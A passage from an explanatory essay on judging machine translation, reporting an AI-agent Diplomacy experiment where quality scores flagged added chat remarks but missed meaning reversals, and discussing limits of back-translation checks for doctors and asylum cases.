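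The second task was a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and then move their forces. AI agents played all seven countries. Four negotiated in English and three in Arabic, French or German. One of five models translated between them. Over 75 games, translation quality scores were only weakly related to how often the players' orders failed or their forces collided.

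The translations contained 2,142 added chat remarks such as "here is the translation". Games with more of these remarks had lower quality scores (a correlation of −0.93), but the remarks had almost no relation to failed orders (0.03). In 46 messages, the translation turned "disarmament" into "armament". These reversals had almost no relation to the quality score (0.08), but games with more of them had more failed orders (0.32) and more collisions (0.34). The correlations do not prove that the mistranslations caused the failures, and people might have asked what a strange message meant. Still, a doctor or clerk who relied on such a score would be warned about the chat remarks but not the reversals.

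### Time, speech and the person being translated

None of these experiments put the reader under time pressure. Mehandru and colleagues told the physicians to ignore legal concerns and assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. Participants in the neighbour experiment took a median of 15 minutes for 20 translations, including the surveys, or about 45 seconds each. At that pace, a 200-sentence asylum statement would take two and a half hours. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room might stop comparing after a few sentences.

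The experiments also used written text, which a reader can reread. In a spoken consultation, the doctor would have to listen to a back-translation after every remark. LingualAI takes almost ten seconds to translate one message, and translating it back could double the wait.

The physician, neighbour and museum experiments covered only Chinese and Spanish, for which translation systems have plenty of training text. AskQE's tests added other languages, including Hindi and Tagalog, but not Pashto, Somali or Tigrinya. A system that is weak in one of those languages would have to translate both into it and back, so the reader would see more errors in the back-translation and have less idea which step caused them.

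No one tested patients or asylum seekers either. The physicians guessed whether a patient would understand the Chinese, but no Chinese-speaking patient read it. The speaker may be the best person to check a back-translation of testimony, because she knows what happened. If someone had translated the Afghan woman's English statement back into Pashto and read it to her, she might have heard "we" and objected. The US asylum form requires preparers to do a human version of this check by reading the form back to the applicant.
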